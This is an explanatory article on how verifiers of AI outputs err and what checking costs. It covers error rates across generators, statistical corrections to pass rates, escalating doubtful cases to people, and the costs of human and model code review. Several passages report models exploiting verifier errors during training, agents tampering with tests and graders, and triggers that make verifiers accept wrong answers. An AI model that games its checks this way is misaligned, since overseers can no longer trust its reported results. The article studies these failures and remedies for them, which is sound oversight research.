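A verifier's error rates can change even if the verifier stays the same, because a better generator makes different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without reference answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

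Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues found that such answers look sound to the verifier.

This can make a verifier nearly useless. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer. If the generator is right half the time and the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 76%. If the generator is right 90% of the time and the verifier rejects 17% of wrong answers, filtering raises the share only from 90% to 92%.

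Fixed test suites show the same drift. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false positives with weak models, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Both findings can be true because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, at Iyengar's rates, if the weak model were right 20% of the time and the strong one 90%, and all correct programs passed, 5.7% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's.

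Resetting the threshold can remove the drift in verifiers that return a score, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to reset. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than a smaller one's. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did.

These comparisons involve different generators, so they don't prove that the same thing happens as one model improves in training. Direct evidence is limited. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. This trend didn't appear with a strong judge or with the MBPP tests.

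### Remedies and what they were tested against

Most remedies address one kind of error, and researchers have usually tested them only against that kind. These are the main results that Gupta and Joshi report:

| Remedy | Tested against | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the rewards for known error rates | Random errors and rejections caused by format | Accuracy of 31.2% instead of 20.4% with planted format errors; gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real rule-based checker | Failed on wrong references taken from the model's own errors |
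| Ask a small model to review rejected answers | Correct answers rejected by rules | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step | The small model's false acceptance rate is unknown |
| Retrain the judge on inputs that fooled it | Contentless answers | Prevented all eight collapses | A new search found inputs that still passed 9 to 31% of the time |
| Repair the weakest test suites | Wrong programs that pass | Repairing 18 suites removed about half of the expected wrong acceptances | Covers only the faults that an audit finds |
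| Restrict access to the tests and grader | Agents that tamper with them | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success | Mostly tested outside training |
| Use a trusted verifier on some steps | Planted triggers | Every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay; preventing collapse took every second step | The model kept producing the trigger |

Making a verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers may do little to improve training. One trained verifier was far more accurate than a standard maths checker, but using it for rewards added only 0.8 points. Testing on fixed answers also can't reveal a trigger that the model discovers later and that makes the verifier pass wrong answers.

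In their survey, Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, consistent and exploitable errors together. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable acceptances during training, each on a single task or a few models. They therefore recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting a verifier error.

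## Measuring a verifier's errors with few human labels

To measure a verifier's errors, people label a sample of outputs as correct or wrong and compare the labels with the verifier's verdicts. The sample should come from the generator in use, because a verifier's error rates depend on the outputs it checks. It should also exclude examples used to write or tune the verifier, because they usually make it look more accurate than it is.

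### How many labels it takes

Only wrong outputs help measure a verifier's false acceptance rate, and a good generator produces few of them. To find 100 wrong outputs, people have to label about 1,000 random outputs if the generator is right 90% of the time, or about 10,000 if it is right 99% of the time.

Labelling only the rejected outputs is quicker but can't reveal the false acceptance rate. The verifier from the earlier examples accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, people who label only its rejections will find 80 of them. Unless they also label some accepted outputs, they can't tell whether the verifier missed 20 wrong outputs or 200.

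A team can also write wrong outputs on purpose, as in VerifierBench. It can make as many as it needs, but these mistakes may be easier or harder for the verifier to catch than the generator's own.

Even 100 wrong outputs give only a rough estimate of a verifier's false acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts 20 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If it accepts none, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a verifier with that rate has a 5% chance of rejecting all 100. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000, which may be necessary when the generator is very unreliable, takes about 3,000 wrong outputs, all of them rejected.

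### Correcting an observed pass rate

Benchmarks often report the share of outputs that a verifier passes as if it were the share that are correct. The two differ because some wrong outputs pass and some correct ones fail. If *t* is the true share of correct outputs, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

observed pass rate = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a* = *a* + *t*(1 − *r* − *a*)

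The last bracket is the Youden index, so solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ Youden index

If the example verifier passes 65% of a generator's outputs, the true share of correct outputs is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 60%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978.

The result is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. With a false acceptance rate of 13%, the same pass rate would mean that 63% of outputs are correct, and with 29% it would mean 55%. The 100 labelled wrong outputs therefore narrow the share of correct outputs only to about 55% to 63%, even if the false rejection rate is known exactly.

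Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes all the sources of sampling error. If *s* is the observed pass rate on *n* outputs and *J* the Youden index, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (wrong outputs labelled) + *t*² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ (correct outputs labelled)] ÷ *J*²

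With 100 labels of each kind and an unlimited number of verdicts, the margin of error in the example is about 5 percentage points. Because the formula divides by *J*², a verifier with half the Youden index needs roughly four times as many labels for the same margin, or more if its error rates are also harder to estimate.

The formula also shows which outputs to label. When most outputs are correct, (1 − *t*)² is small, so uncertainty about the false acceptance rate has little effect on the corrected pass rate. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten correct and ten wrong outputs, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two groups. For a generator that is right 90% of the time, they would label about two wrong outputs for every seven correct ones. A company that wants to know how many wrong outputs get past the verifier still needs to label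 many wrong ones.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two comments in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With three errors in 94, the true error rate on dissimilar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%, which matters a lot if few of the 65,704 pairs are similar. The researchers included this uncertainty in their intervals but had to assume that the error rates were the same across all the pairs.

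### Error rates from another generator

A verifier's error rates can differ greatly between generators, so rates measured on one generator's outputs may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

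The judge's raw verdicts wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made this worse, widening the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Testing for such differences requires human labels on outputs from every generator, which removes much of the saving in labelling. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting an agent's score only where the labelled data covers that agent, and otherwise reporting a range of possible scores. The paper does not test this procedure on real evaluations with live judges.

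### Prediction-powered inference

A different method estimates the verifier's overall bias without separating its two kinds of error. People label a random sample of outputs, and the verifier judges both that sample and a much larger unlabelled set. The estimate is

verifier's pass rate on the unlabelled set + (share correct − verifier's pass rate, both on the labelled sample)

If people find that 61% of 200 outputs are correct and the verifier passes 66% of them, its pass rate is 5 points too high. If it then passes 65% of 10,000 other outputs, subtracting those 5 points gives an estimate that 60% are correct. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, and Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A refinement called PPI++ gives the verifier's verdicts less weight when they correlate less strongly with the human labels. If the verdicts are unrelated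 to the labels, the estimate is the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample.

Here are the margins of error for the example verifier, with 200 random labels, an unlimited number of verdicts and a generator that is right 60% of the time:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with estimated error rates | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 points |

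The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the verifier's error rates, without using the direct evidence that 61% of the sample was correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches mathematically and also favours PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts.

The correction can be worse than using no verifier. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often must be right more than 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. At 90%, the correction helps only if the generator's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

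PPI is reliable only if the labelled sample resembles the unlabelled outputs. If a team deliberately collects equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, the example verifier's pass rate on that set is 7.5 points too high. For a generator that is right 90% of the time, the pass rate is 87.5%, and plain PPI would subtract 7.5 points to get 80%. The error-rate correction gives the right answer, (87.5 − 20) ÷ 0.75 = 90%, as long as the verifier's two error rates are the same on both sets.

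### Allowing for uncertain error rates

Some decisions require only evidence that a generator's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a rejection rate for the verifier and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If the limit is 10%, the example verifier would reject 12.5% of outputs from a generator exactly at the limit. The method would approve a generator only if the verifier rejects less than about 9.2% of its outputs, given 10,000 verdicts, 100 labels of each kind and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a generator at the limit.

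If the error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be about 12%. Feng and colleagues call the difference in performance between using known and estimated error rates the "oracle gap". Here, most of the gap comes from uncertainty about the false rejection rate, because nearly all the outputs are correct. The method is less likely than PPI to approve a generator that is good enough, but it shows how the verifier errs, which helps in choosing a better verifier.

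When labels are very scarce, a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within ranges learned from the labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that used separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

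*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) develops another approach, which is to report only what the known limits on the error rates imply. In the running example, 5 wrong rejections among 100 correct outputs put the false rejection rate between about 2% and 11%. With a false acceptance rate of 13% to 29% and a pass rate of 65%, between 52% and 68% of outputs are correct. This range is wider than the earlier ones because it allows for the worst combination of the two error rates.

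Choosing which outputs to label can also help. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores follow human scores. It draws 20 random subsets of the outputs, and people label the subset where the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with those models on the full set. Compared with random selection, this reduced the estimation error by 18.7% on average and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy.

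Collecting more verdicts from a judge can't fully replace human labels. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that compares answers in pairs and may favour elaborate ones. If elaborate answers win more often, either they are better or the judge is biased towards elaboration, and both explanations predict the same verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help tell the two explanations apart. Trusted labels can distinguish them, and so can showing the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version.

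### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on all unbiased methods of this kind. Suppose the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Then no unbiased method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts it uses. The theorem assumes that the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and that people label a random sample.

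The share of human labels that a verifier can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited verdicts, the best unbiased method still needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as human labelling alone. Saving more than half the labels therefore requires ρ² above 0.5.

A judge that is no more accurate than the model can't reach this, because its ρ² is at most 0.5. If 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs are wrong, such a judge makes at least 50 errors. If it catches 30 of the wrong outputs, it misses 20, so at least 30 of its errors are false rejections. The same reasoning works for any number caught, so at most half of the judge's rejections are justified, which means its flag precision is at most 0.5. For any judge better than chance, ρ² is no greater than flag precision times flag recall, so it can't exceed 0.5 either.

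The example verifier's savings shrink as the generator improves, although its error rates stay the same:

| Generator's accuracy | Verdicts that match the truth | Labels needed, relative to human labelling alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89.0% | 41% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 54% |
| 95% | 94.3% | 67% |
| 99% | 94.9% | 90% |

The theorem applies only to the last two rows, where the generator is more accurate than the verifier. The verifier agrees with the truth increasingly often but becomes less useful for estimating the generator's accuracy.

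In practice, judges have reduced the number of human labels needed only modestly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Dorner and colleagues found that judges cut the labels needed by less than half, and often by far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4 came close to halving the labels for some models but never cut them by more than half. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to cut the labels by more than half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models used.

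The theorem doesn't cover judges that are more accurate than the model they evaluate. If a judge makes one-fifth as many errors as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. A judge can be more accurate than the model when checking is much easier than producing, or when there is enough data to train a specialised verifier. The limit also doesn't apply to biased methods such as the one by Shen and colleagues. Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling can exceed the limit in principle, but it rarely saved more than half the labels in experiments with strong models.

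The theorem also doesn't cover using a verifier as a filter. With the 95% accurate generator in the table, filtering with the example verifier raises the share of correct outputs from 95% to 98.9%, even though the verifier saves only a third of the labels needed to measure the generator's accuracy.

### Sending doubtful outputs to people

A verifier that reports its confidence can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. The company has to choose a confidence threshold, and the model's own confidence scores are a poor guide to where to set it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that model judges overestimated how often people would agree with them, both when they stated their confidence in words and when researchers read it from the model's probabilities.

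One method uses labelled examples to set the threshold. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the examples above it. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, lowers the threshold a little and repeats, stopping before the upper limit exceeds the target.

For example, a company might want at least 90% agreement and accept a 10% risk that the method misses this target. At a strict threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 examples. The upper limit on its disagreement rate is then about 8%, so the company can lower the threshold. At a lower threshold, the judge disagrees on 25 of 300 examples, or 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%. This exceeds the 10% disagreement allowed, so the threshold is too low.

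Jung and colleagues tried this on comparisons of written summaries, using 500 labelled examples and the same 90% target. Their system started with a cheap model, passed doubtful cases to stronger ones, and gave no verdict if none was confident enough. It judged 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. A version that used GPT-4 as the only judge and relied on the observed disagreement rate, ignoring its uncertainty, met the target in 47.5% of trials.

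Later methods are designed to leave fewer cases undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases a second way and abstains only if they remain uncertain, and the guarantee still holds. The method needs the model's internal scores, which many commercial models don't provide.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. The company needs new labels if it changes its generator or trains the generator against the judge. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all the cases the judge decides, so agreement could be much lower for one type of customer or document.

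For a verifier that accepts or rejects outputs, the company should use the same procedure to set a limit on the share of accepted outputs that are incorrect. Overall agreement with human labels is the wrong target because a verifier that accepts everything scores well when most outputs are correct.

The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* concerns agreement with the annotators' majority opinion, which can be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers similar guarantees and warns against reading them as certificates of correctness.

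### When the human labels are wrong

A few labelling errors can make a good verifier look very unreliable. If a generator is right on 950 of 1,000 outputs, and an annotator mislabels 5% of the correct outputs and 5% of the wrong ones, the annotator marks about 95 outputs as wrong, half of which are actually correct. A perfect verifier would accept that half, so its false acceptance rate would appear to be 50%.

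*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for an annotator's mistakes if the annotator's error rates are known and the annotator and verifier err independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle mistakes, their errors are probably not independent, and the verifier can look better than it is because the annotator marks as correct some of the wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) treats human labels as uncertain evidence in a statistical model, which at least avoids reporting more certainty than the labels support.

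Expert answer keys contain errors too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, all supplied by specialists. It converts the answers into numbers that are hard to guess, so that grading doesn't rely on a language model. GPT-6 Astra was initially marked wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When the specialists rechecked their solutions to these problems, they found subtle errors, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

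Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. If three faulty solutions had stayed in the answer key, it would have scored 46, and three of its four apparent failures would have been errors in the key. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so the key now accepts the different conventions the models chose.

Rechecking only the disagreements can favour the model, because a wrong answer that matches a mistake in the answer key is never rechecked. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance when the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a model and an answer key could share a mistake. Also rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would give an estimate of how often they do.

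## What checking costs, by people and by machine

The main cost of a human check is people's time. An automated verifier replaces some of that time with computing, which is often cheap, but it also requires work that is easy to overlook when estimating costs, such as labelling test data and investigating false alarms.

### The parts of each bill

Suppose the company that processes invoices has a clerk compare every extracted record with the scanned page. It pays for four things:

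- Time per item: the clerk needs a few minutes to find the page and compare the fields.
- Waiting: a record that sits in the clerk's queue over a weekend can make a payment late.
- Fatigue: the clerk reads the two-hundredth record of the day less carefully than the first.
- Missed faults: the clerk sometimes approves a payment to the wrong supplier.

If a program checks the records instead, the bill has other parts:

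- Building: someone writes the check and tests it.
- Labelled data: if the generator is right 90% of the time, people have to label about 1,000 random records to find 100 wrong ones.
- Running: adding up line items costs almost nothing, but a language model charges for every token.
- Sorting false alarms: the clerk still opens every rejected record, including the correct ones.
- Upkeep: a new generator or invoice format means new tests and new labels.

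The program misses faults too, and a wrong payment costs the same whether a person or the program missed it. Most published figures cover only one or two of these costs, usually a machine's running cost or a person's hours.

### What human review takes and what it misses

Software developers spend about a day a week reviewing each other's code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, and the median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours a week. Open-source participants averaged 6.4 hours in a 2013 survey cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025). The two groups are too different to show whether review time has grown.

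Code review used to be more elaborate. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which the author and reviewers met to go through the code. These inspections took as much as 3% of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) notes that later researchers found the formality made reviews longer but did not help reviewers find more defects.

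The share of faults that reviewers find is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many faults there are. Fagan reported that inspections found 82% of the errors in one program and that unit tests found the rest, but the 82% is a share of only the errors that somebody eventually found. In a 2013 experiment by Anne Edmundson and colleagues, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application for security holes, and none found all the confirmed ones.

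Everyday code review mostly catches problems other than functional bugs. In one study cited in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), 75% of the defects that reviewers found made the code harder to maintain without changing what it did. A Microsoft study concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors in a program's logic. *The End of Code Review* quotes that study to argue that agents should replace human inspection, so it may emphasize the weaknesses of human review. Still, a machine that only finds functional bugs, however cheaply, would leave much of the reviewers' current work undone.

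Reviewers also pay less attention to the later parts of a change and review large changes less effectively. Reviewsaur, a company that sells review tools, analyzed 77,949 merged pull requests for *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) and found that reviewers gave each line about a quarter as much attention in changes of more than 1,000 lines as in mid-sized ones. In 509 cases, the approval came sooner than anyone could have read the code.

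One expert's verdict can be expensive and still be a poor standard for a machine, because a second expert often disagrees. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, two committees independently judged the same 882 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. Committees that accepted the same share at random would have disagreed on about 35%. The AI safety researchers in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance until they had discussed the proposals.

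### How AI-written code has added to the load

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the number of significant lines per human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines to review. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the fall.

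In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

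| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge than comparable ones. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts don't capture code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and He and colleagues had no data on production incidents.

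Newman and colleagues found that, of the developers who could compare, 56% felt more mentally drained by review than before AI-assisted coding and 24% did not. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But developers who used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the first to look for help.

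In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so the results suit its business.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, the arrangement in which shared errors are most likely. More respondents said their organisations track AI token use (30%) than defects that reach production (22%).

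*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers in some open-source AI research repositories now write roughly half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. This drop is consistent with reviewers reading less closely, but it could also mean that the code is cleaner.

### What model reviewers cost

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports unusually detailed running costs for a system the company built for its own engineers. Up to seven specialised model reviewers examine each change, and a coordinating model removes duplicates and doubtful findings. In 30 days in March and April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews at an average cost of $1.19 each. A typical change went through 2.7 reviews as its author pushed fixes, so reviewing it cost about $3.20.

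The price depends on how much checking a change gets:

| Change | Model agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 lines | 2 | $0.20 |
| Up to 100 lines | 4 | $0.67 |
| Larger, or touching security-sensitive files | 7 or more | $1.68 |

The median automated review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, whereas engineers had often waited hours for a first human review. These are Cloudflare's own figures, and they exclude the cost of building the system. Cloudflare also counts one of the models as free because it runs on a service the company sells, although that model read 11.7 billion tokens in the month.

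Cloudflare published neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Engineers used the emergency override on only 0.6% of changes, but this doesn't measure false alarms, because a developer can ignore a wrong comment without overriding anything. The company says the system doesn't replace human review, so its cost is added to the cost of the reviewers' time.

Sorting the findings may cost more than producing them. The system reported 1.2 findings per review. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes on each, that adds about $2.40 per review, twice the model bill. The figure may be lower because some findings repeat from one review to the next. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about AI comments, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

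False alarms can outnumber justified ones. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), model reviewers accepted only about 1% of buggy programs but rejected 14 to 16% of good ones. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, the reviewers would raise about 10 justified alarms and 13 or 14 false ones. Asking for an explanation and a proposed fix hardly changed how many bugs they caught. These give developers something to inspect and run, which might help them identify false alarms faster, but nobody has timed this. OpenAI instead tuned its reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss more bugs.

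Messy code takes more work to review, for machines as well as people. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran 465 agent-written changes through the same review-and-fix pipeline with three models. Each extra point on a ten-point quality score was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens. A typical good change scored 6.9 points higher than a typical poor one, which corresponds to roughly 22 to 35% fewer tokens. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the score. The effect also disappeared once they adjusted for file size, so long files may be the real cause.

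#### Graders that follow a rubric

Grading with rubrics gets expensive because a judge may need a separate call for every criterion. In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) had models grade an AI agent's work on 40 legal tasks with 2,348 criteria, or about 59 per task. With one call per criterion, the judge receives the same long document about 59 times. Putting all of a task's criteria into a single call cost about a tenth as much with the same model.

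The saving came with lower accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly passed 10.7% of the failed criteria when it judged them one at a time and 15.6% when it judged them together. Telling it to break each criterion into a checklist lowered these rates only to 9.5% and 14.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was cheaper than the larger Claude models but wrongly passed 48.4% of the failed criteria when it judged them one at a time, too many to justify its lower price.

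"Failed" here means that Claude Opus 4.7 judged the criterion unmet, since no lawyers graded the work. The experiment therefore measures how cheaply other models can match Opus's grades. Even GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on only 95.7% of criteria. The researchers work for LangChain, which sells tools for evaluating agents, and Harvey, which sells legal AI.

In PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, and a grader marks each attempt against a detailed rubric. An expert takes tens of hours to mark one attempt, and even ten hours would cost $1,000 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's automated grader, built on its own model o3-mini, cost about $66 per paper and reached an F1 score of 0.83, where matching the expert marks exactly would score 1.

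It makes no sense to rank these prices, because Cloudflare's $1.19 is for comments on a code change and OpenAI's $66 is for grading a whole research project. Cloudflare also did not measure what its engineers would have spent or found if they had reviewed the same changes themselves.

### FALCON, where the cheapest stages do most of the work

To compare verifiers fairly, they need to judge the same cases. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison with FALCON, a system that checks AI-written code for security holes. A language model writes attack scripts, and a sandbox runs them and records what the program did as a *trace*.

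The verifier judges each trace in up to three stages. It first checks for a crash. It then applies 21 fixed rules, each checking for the visible effect of a known weakness, and clears traces that show nothing suspicious. A language model reads only the traces still undecided.

To test the verifier, Le and colleagues used attack inputs with known right verdicts from a set of 119 security tasks. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the model:

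| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy | Reported model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check | 31.7% | 2.2% | 83.1% | $0 |
| Crash check and rules | 2.6% | 2.3% | 97.5% | $0 |
| All three stages | 0.2% | 2.7% | 98.6% | $0.085 |
| Model reads every trace | 0.2% | 23.9% | 88.0% | $0.634 |
| Model reads the source code | 28.1% | 50.4% | 61.2% | $1.227 |

The paper gives these costs "per example", which can't be right. A verdict on source code used about 1,600 tokens, which cost about one cent at GPT-5.2's list price. The figures probably cover a run through all 119 tasks. The ratios are still informative. The full verifier cost 13% as much as having the model read every trace and 7% as much as having it read the source code.

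The staged version was also more accurate than either method alone. When the model read every trace, it wrongly rejected almost a quarter of the secure cases. In the staged version, the rules had already decided most of those, so the model didn't judge them. It only had to catch violations that the rules had missed, and it did that well.

The zero costs in the table exclude the work of writing 21 rules, the computing needed to run the programs, and the model that writes the attacks. This test didn't need that model because the inputs already existed. In ordinary use, generating the attacks adds to FALCON's cost, and FALCON misses any hole that no attack triggers.

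A low-cost verdict can also be worthless as feedback. Le and colleagues had a coding model revise its programs over five rounds. With FALCON's feedback, the share of programs that passed hidden tests for both function and security rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. When the feedback came from a model judging the source code, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 percentage points, but the pass rate on the hidden tests did not improve.

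### Why the order of checks matters

Suppose an output has to pass three checks, and the first rejection sends it back to the generator. If check A costs *c*_A and rejects a share *q*_A of outputs, and B likewise, running A first costs *c*_A + (1 − *q*_A)*c*_B per output on average. Running B first costs *c*_B + (1 − *q*_B)*c*_A. A should therefore go first whenever

*c*_A ÷ *q*_A < *c*_B ÷ *q*_B

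In words, the check with the lowest cost per rejection goes first. The rule assumes that each check rejects the same share of outputs wherever it comes in the order. Here it is with invented figures:

| Check | Cost per output | Share rejected | Cost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | $0.01 | 10% | $0.10 |
| Model reviewer | $1 | 20% | $5 |
| Person | $30 | 25% | $120 |

For 1,000 outputs, the tests cost $10, the model reviews the remaining 900 for $900, and a person reads the 720 that are left for $21,600. The total is $22,510, compared with $30,756 in the reverse order, and the same 540 outputs pass either way. Running the cheap checks first also means that people don't have to read code that fails its tests.

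Wang and Smith's *The Verification Stack* describes the order of checks at OpenHands, which sells coding agents. First, a small model scores an agent's work before any code is submitted, and it can stop a failing attempt early. One agent then reviews the submitted change, another runs the software, and people check last. The average time to merge in the company's own repository fell by 58% after the company introduced the review agent. There was no comparison group, and the article gives no costs.

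Ordering alone saved only about a quarter in the example, because a person still read 720 outputs. To save much more, a company has to let some outputs through without a person reading them. Meta does this with a system called RADAR.

RADAR first excludes changes to sensitive code and changes from automated tools without an approved record. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a production incident. Next, a language model reads the change and must put every part into a safe category, such as deleting unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Simple mechanical edits that engineers have approved as a type can skip both models. A change that fails any stage goes to a person.

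By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 332,000. Their median review time was 35% shorter than for changes people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% fall would bring it to zero.

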